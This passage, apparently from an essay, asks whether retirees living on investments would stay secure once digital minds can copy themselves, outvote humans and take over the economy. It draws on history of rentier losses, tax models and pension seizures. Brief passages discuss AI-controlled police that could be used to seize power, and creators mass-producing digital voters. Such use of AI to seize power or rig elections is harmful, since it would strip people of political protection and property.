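A bigger budget would only delay this, because copying stays profitable until the income per mind falls to the cost of running another mind. Shulman and Bostrom imagined that the energy that sustains one human for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year. A human would then cost 120 times as much to support, so an income that just kept a digital mind running would keep a human alive for three days a year. If the government instead spent the money to sustain as much life as possible, nearly all of it would go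 to digital minds.

The couple live on their own property, so they don't need this income. But they would pay taxes to fund it, and no tax could be enough for a population that grew whenever there was money to support it.

### Restricting copies or their votes

Shulman and Bostrom asked what would happen if people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. They expected societies to limit how fast people could reproduce. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet each child's needs, or get a permit under a quota. Similar rules for digital minds would therefore not single them out unfairly.

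A bond would protect the welfare budget better than it would protect elections. If a mind costs $500 a year to run and investments return 5 percent, a bond of $10,000 supports it forever. A rich buyer could still create a million voters for $10 billion. A quota would stop the buyer, but someone would have to enforce it inside private computers. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, accepted this intrusion and suggested that a digital inspector could search a computer, report any crime and then erase its own memory of everything else it saw. A country with strict quotas might also fall behind one that let its digital workforce grow freely.

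Another option is to make a mind share its vote with its copies. A thousand copies would each have a thousandth of a vote, so nobody could win an election by copying. But it would be hard to decide what counts as a copy. A creator could vary each copy's memories and tastes, or train a million new minds that all favored the same tax policy. Copies that weren't made to win votes would also have reason to object, since after thirty years of separate lives they might have little in common.

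Bostrom and Shulman also suggested giving less political power to copies that someone had mass-produced illegally. This would remove much of the motive for making them, but it would punish the copies for what their creator did.

Hanson expected em democracies to weight votes by speed. An em that ran a thousand times as fast as a human would then have a thousand votes, the same as a thousand copies running at human speed. Ems could no longer gain votes by splitting their hardware among more minds, but they could still gain them by buying more hardware. Humans would be much worse off under this system. Among a trillion ems, 8 billion humans would have 0.8 percent of the vote if each mind had one vote, but only 0.0008 percent if each em had a thousand. Retired ems, whom Hanson sees as humanity's allies, would lose 99.9 percent of their voting power when they slowed from a thousand times human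 speed to human speed.

### A separate chamber or a constitution

Humans could instead keep a legislative chamber of their own, with a veto over taxes on property. Britain's landowners had something like this in the House of Lords. In 1909 the Lords rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. The government won enough support in two elections to stay in office, and the king agreed to create hundreds of new lords if the existing ones kept resisting. The Lords gave way to the threat alone, and in 1911 they lost their veto over taxes. To guard against the same threat, a human chamber would need a rule about who counts as human that the larger chamber could not change.

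A constitution could require a large majority for any change to property rights. But if digital minds double every month, they go from half the electorate to three quarters in about seven weeks. The rule would have to be one that no majority could repeal, so something other than voters must enforce it.

Bostrom and Shulman thought that exact copies of an AI mind committed to minority rights could enforce those rights for a very long time without changing their views. They acknowledged that the same method could preserve a tyranny, and warned against making too many permanent choices early.

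Shulman and Bostrom also considered creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect humans. They compared this to people supporting the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family at considerable expense. One might object to designing a mind's political loyalties before it exists. They answered that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, so there may be no neutral choice. I think most legislators would be less troubled by that moral objection than I am by the practical problem that whoever designed the majority would control the elections.

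The protected share might be small. Shulman and Bostrom thought that 0.01 percent of all resources could be at least 90 percent as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. That share of the Sun's output would be far more than humans needed, but the same share of the sunlight that reaches Earth would be only a fifth of what it took to feed them in the earlier example.

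### How much would a poor majority take?

Meltzer and Richard's *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981) presents the standard economic model of this question. In the model, everyone pays the same tax rate on earnings, and the government divides the revenue equally. People who earn less than average gain from the tax, but a higher rate also makes everyone work less. Voters know this, and the voter with the median income decides the rate.

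Suppose a tax at rate t cuts everyone's earnings to a fraction 1 − t of what they would be without it. Let M be the average untaxed income and D the deciding voter's untaxed income. If people trade income against leisure in a simple way, the deciding voter's favourite rate is

$$t = \frac{M-D}{2M-D}$$

If the average is 100 and the deciding voter would earn 80, the tax rate is 17 percent. If that voter would earn 50, the rate is 33 percent. A deciding voter who earns nothing chooses 50 percent, because any higher rate would discourage so much work that it would raise less money.

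The model has no capital, so voters hold back from higher taxes only because people would work less. Taxing land doesn't make land disappear, so a deciding voter who owned none might tax away all of its rent. Taxes on machines would discourage owners from building more, which gives patient voters a reason to keep those taxes lower. In Hanson's em world, the deciding voter would be an em living near subsistence, and a human with modest savings would look rich by comparison.

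The median voter model has only partly matched how much governments redistribute. *On the Size of U.S. Government* added saving and wealth to the model, and its prediction for total American transfers came close to the real figure. But the model also predicts that more unequal places redistribute more, and *Does the median voter model explain the size of government* found little evidence of this in American states from 1979 to 1991. Luo (2021) concluded that the evidence has generally not supported this prediction.

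### Did wider voting rights raise taxes on wealth?

If poor majorities tax the rich whenever they can, taxes on large fortunes should have risen when poor men got the vote. Scheve and Stasavage, in *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), tested this with inheritance taxes from 1816 to 2000. They compared changes in tax rates in countries that extended the vote with changes elsewhere, and did the same for countries that mobilised for mass warfare. They found little evidence that wider voting rights raised the taxes, and very strong evidence that mass mobilisation did.

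France, for example, gave nearly all men the vote in 1848 but taxed what children inherited at only around 1 percent until 1901. In a later book, Scheve and Stasavage found no significant rise in top income or inheritance tax rates in the ten years after countries adopted universal male suffrage. New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation* pointed out that the book did not consider the effect of women's suffrage, which other researchers have linked to progressive economic policies.

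The cost of war doesn't fully explain the pattern. According to Good Authority, a political science blog, only wars that mobilised much of the population led to higher taxes on large fortunes. Governments needed broad consent to send poor men to fight, and taxing the rich helped make the sacrifice look fair. In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2020) added that this happened only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it.

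This history is mildly reassuring about elections but less reassuring about AIs. If AIs fought a country's wars, they could make the same argument that conscripts once made against people who stayed at home and lived on dividends.

California's vote in 2026 fits the same pattern. Voters rejected a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, although almost no voter would have paid it. Only about half of voters with household incomes under $100,000 supported it. Opponents raised roughly ten times as much money as supporters and warned that billionaires would leave, taking their income tax payments with them. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, had already begun cutting ties with the state.

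The couple would have neither defence. They couldn't pay for a campaign, and a government that taxed machines directly would lose nothing if two pensioners moved away. Digital voters might also be harder to sway with advertising, especially if someone had created them to vote for the tax.

### A tax that only idle owners cannot pay

A tax can treat every owner alike and still ruin those who don't use their property to make money. In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), the American writer Henry George proposed taxing away the rent of land, whatever its owner did with it. Many economists like land taxes because they don't reduce the amount of land.

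Suppose the couple grow their own food on an acre and a half, and a data centre company would pay $50,000 a year for the site. A 90 percent tax on its rental value costs them $45,000 a year, nearly all of their income from investments. The company could pay the same tax out of what it earned there. If the couple decide to sell, the price they get is about

$$P = \frac{(1-\tau)R}{r}$$

where R is the yearly rent, τ is the tax rate and r is the return that buyers want. At a 5 percent return, the field is worth $1 million untaxed, $100,000 with a 90 percent tax, and nothing with a 100 percent tax. Owning a field protects the couple from rising land prices, but a full land tax would remove that protection, because they would in effect rent their own field from the government.

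George wanted the public to share the revenue. The tax might protect people who owned no land if the revenue went only to humans, but if every digital mind got an equal share, free copying would reduce the couple's share to almost nothing.

One reply is that AI landowners would fear the same tax, much as Assadi expects them to fear that they would be next after a seizure. A full tax would also reduce the sale value of their own land to zero, and an AI that expected to become obsolete might one day be an idle owner itself. This reply is strongest if most AI voters own land. If a few AIs own most of it, the others gain from the tax, as poorer voters do in Meltzer and Richard's model.

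Owners' fear may also protect the holdings less well against taxes than against seizures. Owners already accept taxes, and if the rate rises by one percentage point a year, there is never an obvious moment for them to panic.

Human owners have often defended themselves successfully. The Lords failed to stop Britain's land taxes, but the taxes raised so little that Parliament repealed the main ones in 1920. *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes* (Walters, 2026) describes a long record of Californians rejecting or limiting taxes at the ballot box. In 1978, after rising house prices had pushed up tax bills, they capped the general property tax at 1 percent of a home's assessed value and limited yearly increases in that value to 2 percent until the home changed hands. Retired homeowners benefited greatly, but they could vote, and many of their younger neighbours also owned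 homes.

### Governments that no longer need their people

Voting offers little protection if governments stop caring what people want. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argued that a state which lives on taxes from AI capital would lose its incentive to look after citizens. They used a formula by Korinek and another economist, Lee Lockwood, for the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of national income:

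$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxes shrink the work that the government can tax. If ε is 1, the most the government can raise by taxing work falls from 37.5 percent of national income when capital's share is 40 percent to about 1 percent when it is 99 percent. The government would then have to rely mainly on taxing capital. Mistreated workers may work less or leave, but a data centre can earn the same whoever owns it, so the government would have less reason to keep the couple happy.

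Irwin and colleagues compared this future to states that depend on oil revenue, and wrote that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That describes Venezuela in recent years much better than Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. Equatorial Guinea is a clearer case of neglect. Oil made its average income one of the highest in Africa, but about three quarters of its people lived in poverty, according to a 2006 household survey. President Teodoro Obiang, who took power in a coup in 1979, needed foreign oil companies much more than he needed his citizens' work.

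Norway found oil in 1969 and did the opposite. It taxes oil profits heavily and saves much of the money in a public fund now worth about $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 per resident. The government aims to spend about 3 percent of the fund a year. Norway had competitive elections, independent courts and capable officials long before it had oil, which probably explains much of the difference. Its example shows that good institutions can survive a windfall. But the government still raises most of its revenue from ordinary taxes and so needs people to work, which means the example doesn't show that such institutions can survive full automation.

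Researchers disagree about how much oil harms democracy in general. Michael Ross, in *The Oil Curse* (2012), found that since about 1980, autocracies with oil have been less likely to become democracies. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic.

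The Gulf monarchies may be the closest match to the couple's position. Qatar's citizens live well on migrants' work and pay no income tax, because gas revenue funds much of the state. Gulf rulers may feel loyal to their citizens, but they also have reason to fear unrest. When uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, wages and other benefits.

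That fear would fade if a government had machines that could put down any revolt. Bostrom and Shulman therefore wanted several groups in society to share control of AI police and soldiers, so nobody could use them to seize power. Rulers of oil states have so far needed human guards, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Some rulers have tried to reduce that risk by hiring foreigners with no ties to the citizens, as Obiang did with his Moroccan guards.

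## How has the wealth of people who live on investments fared in wars, inflations and revolutions?

Others have depended on dividends, rents and interest, as the retired couple would. In 1914 hundreds of thousands of Europeans lived mainly on their investments, and many of them were poor by 1950. Economists have good records of returns for 16 rich countries since 1870, and of total losses for 23 stock markets since 1900. Older cases, such as the English monasteries, can show how owners lost or kept their property, but not how often.

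### What property has earned

*The Rate of Return on Everything* (2019), by Òscar Jordà and four other economists, compares the yearly percentage returns, after inflation, on shares, housing, government bonds and Treasury bills (short-term government debt). Most of its series run from the late nineteenth century to 2015.

| Country | Bills | Bonds | Housing | Shares | Shares, compounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
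| France | −0.5 | 1.5 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Germany | 1.5 | 3.2 | 7.8 | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| Italy | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Japan | 0.7 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| United Kingdom | 1.2 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| United States | 2.2 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| All 16 countries | 1.0 | 2.5 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 4.7 |

The last column matters most to someone who stays invested, because swings in value reduce long-run growth. Across the 16 countries, compound returns were 6.6 percent a year for housing, 2.0 percent for bonds and 0.8 percent for bills. Even if they had earned the average return every year, the couple, who spend $50,000 a year from $1 million, would have run out of money after about 26 years in bonds or about 60 years in shares.

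These averages leave out a few years of hyperinflation, because nobody can measure prices reliably then. Bondholders lost almost everything in Germany between 1920 and 1924, and about 98 percent in Japan between 1944 and 1947. Jordà and colleagues expect that including those years would bring the compounded return on bonds and bills down to near zero.

Jordà and colleagues may have overestimated the return on housing. David Chambers, Christophe Spaenjers and Eva Steiner, in *The Rate of Return on Real Estate* (2021), examined the property accounts of four Oxford and Cambridge colleges from 1901 to 1983. After costs and inflation, the colleges earned about 2.3 percent a year on houses and 4.5 percent on farmland. Four colleges are a small sample, but their accounts record what the owners received, whereas Jordà and colleagues had to combine separate indexes of rents and prices.

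American investors did unusually well. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026) calculated in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* that a dollar put into American shares in 1900 had grown to about $3,300 by the end of 2025, after inflation and with dividends reinvested. A dollar in government bonds had grown to $7.50, and a dollar in bills to $1.80. Shares beat bonds and bills in all 21 countries with unbroken records.

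Dimson and colleagues add that shares and bonds have each lost more than 70 percent several times, while a mix of 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds has never lost more than half. This can't be true of every country, because shares and bonds each lost more than 95 percent in Japan in the 1940s.

### Markets that closed for good

Someone who studies only the stock markets that still exist will overestimate how safe investing used to be. This error is called survivorship bias. To reduce it, Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share prices from 39 markets, including some that had disappeared. From 1921 to 1996, American share prices rose by 4.3 percent a year after inflation, more than in any other country. The median for the other countries was 0.8 percent. Over 75 years, the American rate multiplies prices by about 23, and the median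 rate does not even double them. (Neither figure counts dividends.)

In an earlier version of the study, NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), a world index of surviving markets returned 5.35 percent a year, and including the failed markets reduced this to 4.74 percent. That difference leaves an investor with about a third less money after 74 years. The true difference is probably larger, because the calculation assumed that investors in failed markets lost only half of their money.

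*Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2024* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2024) assumes that investors lost everything in Russia in 1917 and in China in 1949. Russia made up about 6 percent of the world's stock market in 1900, and China about a third of 1 percent. An investor with shares in every market could therefore have survived both revolutions easily, while a Russian who owned only Russian shares was ruined.

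Falling share prices gave owners some warning, but it was hard to interpret. Markets that disappeared fell by 27 percent in their last year, compared with 16 percent for markets that closed and later recovered. American shares fell even further in 2008, by 38 percent, but were not nationalised.

Even a list of 23 markets leaves out several that failed. Global Financial Data's *The Nazis and the Stock Markets* shows that exchanges closed in Poland in 1939, Romania in 1947 and Hungary in 1948, and gives no reopening dates for them. Communist governments took over most large companies in all three countries. The list also can't show which markets came close to failing. Swiss and Swedish investors came through the Second World War well, but a German invasion could have changed that.

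### German savers after 1914

Before the First World War, a German widow with 100,000 marks in government bonds might have received 4,000 marks a year, several times a worker's wage. The government paid for the war mostly by borrowing, and afterwards printed money to cover its deficits. A dollar cost 4.2 marks in 1914 and 4.2 trillion marks in November 1923. By then the widow's bonds would have bought less than a crumb of bread, and the government's entire war debt of 154 billion marks was worth about 15 prewar pfennigs.

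Shares kept much more of their value. Jordà and colleagues estimate that shareholders lost 29 percent after inflation between 1920 and 1924. But prices fell much further in the worst months. The economist Constantino Bresciani-Turroni, who lived in Berlin at the time, calculated in *The Economics of Inflation* (1937) that the carmaker Daimler was worth 327 of its own cars in late 1922. Retirees who had to sell shares in those months to buy food got very little for them, though shareholders who could wait got most of their wealth back.

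Landlords kept their buildings, and inflation wiped out their mortgages. But rent controls had reduced their income to almost nothing, and from 1924 a new tax on houses took part of what they had gained as debtors.

Some creditors recovered part of their money through courts and elections. In November 1923, Germany's highest civil court ruled that a debtor could not in good faith pay off an old mortgage with worthless paper marks. Creditors' associations then campaigned for compensation, as Michael Hughes describes in *Paying for the German Inflation* (1988). In 1925 parliament restored mortgages to 25 percent of their original gold value and most company bonds to 15 percent. People who had held government bonds since before July 1920 could get 12.5 percent through a lottery that ran for thirty years, while later buyers got 2.5 percent. The widow might have had to wait up to thirty years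 to recover 12,500 of her 100,000 marks.

Germany's public pension system also lost its reserves, but unlike the widow, it still had income from workers' contributions and taxes, so it could keep paying pensions.

German shares show good long-run returns in the table above, but not everyone who owned them in 1933 could keep them. The Nazi government forced Jewish Germans to sell businesses cheaply, imposed a special levy on their wealth in 1938, and from 1941 confiscated the property left behind by people it deported. Other Germans bought much of this property. Market-wide records don't show seizures like these because the shares continued to exist under new owners.

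### French rentiers after 1914

French rentiers lost nearly as much as the German widow, but it took decades. The franc had kept its gold value for a century before 1914, and cautious families lived on perpetual government bonds called rentes. A woman with 100,000 francs in 3 percent rentes received 3,000 francs a year. She still received 3,000 francs in 1928, when France fixed the franc at a fifth of its old gold value, and in 1950. By then prices were about a hundred times as high as in 1914, so her income bought what about 30 francs had bought before the war.

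In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, Piketty describes how many heirs used up their capital because they didn't cut their spending quickly enough. A government bondholder whose real income shrinks by a few percent a year, even though she is paid in full, may not notice in time that she is on course to run out of capital.

Shares would not have helped her much. Their compounded return of 0.9 percent a year reflects two world wars and the nationalisation of the coal mines, the power companies and the largest banks after 1944. French housing did far better over the whole period, despite long spells of rent control.

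### Russian owners and their foreign lenders

More than a million French savers had also bought Russian bonds, worth about 12 billion francs in total. The Bolsheviks took power in November 1917 and repudiated these debts within three months. In 1997 Russia agreed to pay France $400 million to settle them. Adjusted for inflation, that was roughly 1 percent of the bonds' original value, not counting eighty years of unpaid interest.

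Inside Russia, the new government took landlords' estates without compensation in 1917, and abolished inheritance and seized large industry in 1918. Its constitution of July 1918 took the vote away from people who lived on interest or rent, and declared that anyone who did not work should not eat. Officials in Petrograd gave former owners the smallest food rations.

*The case for AI property rights* presents the economic collapse that followed as evidence that mass seizure hurts those who carry it out. Lenin had hoped to abolish money, but within a few years he had to let peasants sell grain and traders open shops again. This restored property rights for new traders, but the state kept the banks, the large factories and the land, and most of the old owners got nothing back. By the early 1930s Stalin had shut down the new traders as well.

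Owners kept mainly what they could carry or had already sent abroad. Prince Felix Yusupov, whose family had been among the richest in Russia, escaped with jewels and two Rembrandts, and sold the paintings in 1921 for £100,000. Many less fortunate émigrés drove taxis in Paris.

### Japanese landlords after 1945

Before 1945, tenants worked nearly half of Japan's farmland, and their landlords had powerful allies in parliament. The American occupation overrode them. Under a law of 1946, absentee landlords had to sell all their leased land to the government. Landlords who lived nearby could keep about two and a half acres of leased land in most of the country. The government resold the land it bought to the tenants.

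The landlords received compensation, but largely in bonds and at prices fixed in 1945. Consumer prices rose more than 4,500 percent between 1944 and 1947, according to Jordà and colleagues. By the time landlords could spend the money, it bought only a few percent of what it once would have. Families who farmed their own fields could generally keep around seven acres, so the couple would probably have kept their wheat field if they had worked it themselves. Ronald Dore's *Land Reform in Japan* (1959) is the standard account.

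Financial wealth did no better. A one-time tax took 25 to 90 percent of fortunes above 100,000 yen, and the occupation broke up the conglomerates that a few families controlled. According to Dimson and colleagues, Japanese shares lost 96 percent of their real value from 1939 to 1948. The stock exchange stayed closed from September 1945 to May 1949 (Global Financial Data), so many owners could not easily have sold even at those prices.

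If the couple's $1 million had fallen by 96 percent, they would have had $40,000 left, less than one year's spending. Japanese shares later rose enormously, but people who had already sold theirs to buy food gained nothing from the recovery.

### Owners that lasted for centuries

British bondholders did much better in the nineteenth century. From 1815 to 1914 the government never missed a payment on its perpetual bonds, known as consols, and goods cost less in 1914 than in 1815. A holder of £10,000 in consols received £300 a year for most of that time, before the government lowered the rate from 3 to 2.5 percent. The government had reason to keep paying, because many members of Parliament owned such bonds, most poor men could not vote until the 1880s, and ministers knew they would need to borrow for the next war.

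After 1914 those conditions disappeared. Prices had risen about a hundredfold by 2015, when the government paid back the last of its perpetual bonds at face value. A family that had held £10,000 of them since 1914 got back £10,000, which bought only about as much as £100 had in 1914.

Some debts have lasted even longer. Yale University owns a bond that a Dutch water board issued in 1648 for 1,000 guilders. It still pays about 11 euros a year in interest.

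The colleges of Oxford and Cambridge protected themselves better because they owned land and their rents partly followed the price of food. A law of 1576 required them to take at least a third of their rent in wheat and malt, or in money at the market price of the grain. Two centuries later, Adam Smith reported in *The Wealth of Nations* that this third commonly brought in nearly twice as much as the other two-thirds, which was fixed in money. Merton College has lived on its property since 1264.

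In 1530 the English monasteries looked at least as safe. There were more than 800 religious houses, and some had owned their estates for over five hundred years under royal charters. A royal survey of 1535 put their net income at about £136,000 a year, probably more than the Crown's regular income. Henry VIII needed money and had just broken with the pope. Parliament let him close the smaller houses in 1536, and a northern rebellion in defence of the monasteries failed. When the abbot of Glastonbury refused to surrender his abbey, the king's officers hanged him. By the spring of 1540 every house had been closed.

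Most monks who cooperated received pensions, typically around £5 a year, but these lost much of their value as the government debased the coinage. David Knowles describes this in the third volume of *The Religious Orders in England* (1959).

The seizure doesn't seem to have made other landowners afraid for their own estates. They bought the monks' land from the Crown, and so had a strong interest in keeping it. When the Catholic queen Mary I restored the pope's authority in the 1550s, Parliament agreed only after the pope had let the buyers keep the land.

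The colleges worried that they would be next, because a law of 1545 let Henry dissolve them too. They lobbied the queen, Catherine Parr, and other friends at court, and the king spared them and founded a large new one. They had trained many of his officials, and he needed more. The monks had prayed for the dead, but powerful people had stopped believing that this service was worth the land. Retired humans might be more like the monks than the colleges, since AIs would not need humans to train anyone.

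### Did war and taxes destroy the great fortunes?

Piketty estimates that private wealth in Britain and France fell from six or seven years of national income in 1910 to two or three in 1950. Wartime destruction accounts for at most about a third of the fall in any large European country. He blames the rest on lost foreign assets, low saving, and policies such as rent control and nationalisation that reduced asset values. High taxes on income and inheritance then stopped large fortunes from recovering.

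In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that throughout history only mass warfare, violent revolution, state collapse and deadly epidemics have greatly reduced inequality. In Japan, one of his strongest examples, the richest 1 percent of estates lost about 97 percent of their real value between 1936 and 1949.

The economist Daniel Waldenström disagrees about the West. In *Richer and More Equal* (2024), he argues that the share of wealth held by the rich fell mainly because ordinary people bought homes and built up pension savings. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, and its rich mostly stayed rich. The share of wealth owned by its richest 1 percent still fell from more than half to about a fifth over the twentieth century, because other people's wealth grew faster.

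Scheidel seems right about Japan and Waldenström about Sweden. Only the Japanese kind of levelling threatens the couple's survival. In the Swedish kind, their share of wealth shrinks because others are saving too.

Trammell and Patel suggest that if people use AI to lock in a more stable world, the violent shocks that used to break up old fortunes might stop. They consider this a reason to expect extreme inequality, but it would also remove the main historical threat to small investors. However, permanent rules would help the couple only if those rules protected people like them.

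### Property and promises in modern pensions

Today's retirees depend less on property than the rentiers of 1914 did. The OECD's *Pensions at a Glance* (2023) reports that people over 65 in rich countries get, on average, more than half of their income from public pensions and other transfers, about a quarter from work, and less than a fifth from workplace pensions and other returns on capital. So the comfortable lives of most pensioners are mainly evidence that taxpayers and voters are willing to support them, and only partly evidence that property protects them.

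A public pension is usually a weaker legal claim than a share. Ephram Nestor paid American Social Security taxes for 19 years, but the government stopped his pension when it deported him in 1956 for having once been a Communist. The Supreme Court upheld the loss of his pension in 1960, ruling that workers have no accrued property right in their future benefits. But pensions have had strong political support, because old people vote in large numbers and most younger people expect to retire. Greece cut pensions deeply after 2010, but only when it could no longer borrow.

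Private pensions have not always been safer. Argentina took over nearly $30 billion of private pension savings in 2008. Two years later, Hungary took most of its citizens' private accounts by telling savers that they would lose future rights to a state pension if they kept them. In 2014, Poland moved about half of the assets in its private pension funds to the state and cancelled the government bonds among them. All three governments were elected and short of money, and all three promised savers state pensions in return.

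Under full automation, both kinds of pension would have to come from taxing machines or owning them, and the support of workers who expect to retire would count for much less.

### A rough yearly risk

The 23 markets that Dimson and colleagues follow from 1900 to 2023 cover about 2,730 market-years, excluding the decades when Russia and China had no market. Dividing the number of severe losses by the number of market-years gives a yearly risk, which compounds over time like the risk in Caplan's calculation. The result depends on what counts as severe. Revolutions destroyed everything in Russia and China. Shares also lost around 90 percent or more within a decade in at least three other cases: Germany and Japan in the 1940s, and Portugal after its revolution of 1974. For government bonds, a rough count gives eight such losses: Russia, China, Austria, France, Italy, Japan, and Germany twice.

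| Severe loss | Cases | Yearly risk | Chance of avoiding it for 100 years | Chance of avoiding it for 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolution takes everything | 2 | 0.07% | 93% | 48% |
| Shares lose about 90% or more | 5 | 0.18% | 83% | 16% |
| Government bonds lose about 90% or more | 8 | 0.29% | 75% | 5% |

These numbers are very imprecise because they are based on only two revolutions. The true yearly risk of losing everything could plausibly be from 0.01 to 0.26 percent, which would put the chance of lasting 1,000 years at 92 to 7 percent. Almost all of the losses happened between 1914 and 1949, so a constant yearly risk is a poor description of any particular century. The countries are also not a random sample, since they had stock markets in 1900 and left records that historians could use.

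A single family faces more danger than a whole market, because it can lose its property to fraud, bad luck or a government that singles it out. If these dangers raised the yearly risk of loss to 0.5 percent, the family's chance of avoiding loss would be 61 percent over a century and 0.7 percent over a millennium.

Spreading investments across the world would have helped greatly. In its worst five years, from 1916 to 1920, the world index of Dimson and colleagues lost 58 percent before later recovering. A global investor never lost 90 percent, as long as governments let her keep her foreign assets. (The victors of both world wars confiscated German private property abroad.) But 124 years without a 90 percent loss is weak evidence about the next thousand. Even if the risk were 2.4 percent a year, there would be about a one in twenty chance of going 124 years without one. Diversification also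 depended on revolutions staying within borders, so it would protect investors much less against AIs that operated everywhere.

### What past rentiers could still do

Past rentiers had ways to survive after losing their property. When the German widow's bonds became worthless, she could take in lodgers, look for work, or vote for a party that promised compensation. Perhaps one and a half million people left Russia after the revolution, and most of them found paid work. Under full automation, a ruined owner could not earn a living in any country. Losses that left past rentiers poor might therefore kill the couple, and their yearly risk of death could be close to their yearly risk of severe loss.

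Other differences favour the couple. They could buy inflation-linked bonds and a fund that owns shares in dozens of countries, which hardly anyone could do in 1914. The governments that ruined earlier owners usually had armies to pay or hungry people to satisfy, and both pressures might be much weaker in a very rich automated economy.

High returns would also make partial losses easier to survive. At the 30 percent return in the earlier example, about $167,000 would cover the couple's spending forever. They could lose 80 percent of their million and still have $200,000, enough to recover. At a 5 percent return, the same loss would leave them less than five years of food and rent. They would need returns to stay high after the loss, but in Germany and Japan the events that destroyed people's savings also stopped much of the economy from working.

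## Which safeguards could protect holdings, and what about people who own little?

Property rights protect only people who own something. Trammell and Patel report that about 25 percent of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 percent owned no shares in 2022. The *World Inequality Report 2026* estimates that the poorer half of the world's adults own about 2 percent of all wealth. The 2022 edition gave the same share, which it calculated as roughly $4,100 per adult. Nobody seems to have an equally good worldwide count of people without shares, but most people outside rich countries probably own none.

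The assets poorer people do have may lose their value. For most workers, the largest asset is their future pay. At a 5 percent discount rate, 35 years of wages at $60,000 are worth about $1 million today, as much as the retired couple's fund. Full automation could wipe that out without anyone breaking a law. Many Americans with negative wealth borrowed against those future wages, so they would keep the debt and lose the means to repay it. Houses are a weak substitute for wages as a store of wealth. Trammell and Patel argue that most of a cheap house's price comes from the building, which slowly wears out, or from being near other people, and they expect both to matter less.

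Poor countries face a similar problem. They have often grown faster than rich ones by importing machines for their underused workers to use. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up growth to slow or stop under full automation, which would leave each country's income roughly in proportion to the capital it started with.

Keeping everyone alive should eventually be cheap. Paying 8.3 billion people $10,000 each a year would cost $83 trillion a year, about 70 percent of what the world now produces. After tenfold growth it would cost 7 percent of output, and after thousandfold growth 0.07 percent. Zvi therefore thinks a very small tax would be enough, if people can still enforce one. The danger is probably greatest in the early years, when wages may have collapsed and output has not yet grown much.

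### Limits on spending and selling

In a trust, a trustee holds the property and pays the beneficiaries under rules the founder wrote. Many trusts bar beneficiaries from selling their future payments and stop most creditors from claiming them. These restrictions protect beneficiaries from swindlers and from their own impatience.

Suppose the couple put their $1 million into a trust that pays out at most 4 percent of its value each year. They could never empty it by overspending. But it would pay them at most $40,000 a year when they need $50,000, and at most $8,000 after an 80 percent crash. A rule that protects the capital may therefore leave its owners without enough to live on. The founder could allow extra payments in an emergency, but then somebody has to decide what counts as one, and could abuse that power, as Osage guardians did. Legislatures can also undo such arrangements. One to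 two centuries ago, most Western countries abolished entails, which had stopped heirs from selling family land.

The law can also bar owners from selling a minimum holding and creditors from taking it. In 1971 Congress settled Alaska Native land claims by giving 44 million acres and about $960 million to new corporations, with Alaska Natives as the shareholders. They could not sell their shares for 20 years, and in 1987 Congress extended the ban indefinitely, though a corporation's shareholders can vote to lift it. Under an earlier policy with weaker limits, Congress began dividing reservations into private plots in 1887, and Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934 through sales, unpaid taxes and the government's disposal of "surplus" land.

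The Alaskan ban on selling shares worked much better, but the 1971 law gave no shares to children born afterwards, and many of the corporations have never issued them any. A ban on selling also leaves the owner badly exposed to dilution. A unit in a broad fund would probably be a better inalienable holding than a field or one company's shares, because the fund could change its investments while the owner kept the unit.

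### Giving everyone a share

A government could give people capital. Russia tried this in 1992, when it gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. People could sell the vouchers freely, and many quickly sold them for very little or handed them to investment funds that later disappeared.

Cash payments have a similar weakness. Astral Codex Ten imagines a year in which investments grow a thousandfold and everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. Someone who invests half of it ends the year with $25 million, while someone who spends it all has only next year's payment to rely on.

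A public wealth fund avoids this by keeping the capital and paying out only part of the return. Alaska's fund, which began with oil revenue, pays each resident about $1,000 a year (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). Norway's fund supports public services instead of paying residents directly. The Fulcrum, an American politics site, reports that it now contributes more to the state budget than oil profits do. The government aims to spend 3 percent of the fund each year, which is about $11,000 per resident.

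Neither would replace a wage. To pay every American $25,000 a year at a 3 percent payout, a fund would need about $286 trillion, more than everything American households now own. A fund large enough to support people under full automation would be possible only after a great deal of growth, or if returns were high enough to allow a much larger payout.

The payout also depends on politics. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the dividend because the state was short of money. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital, but the legislature decides each year how much residents receive.

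### Insurance against automation

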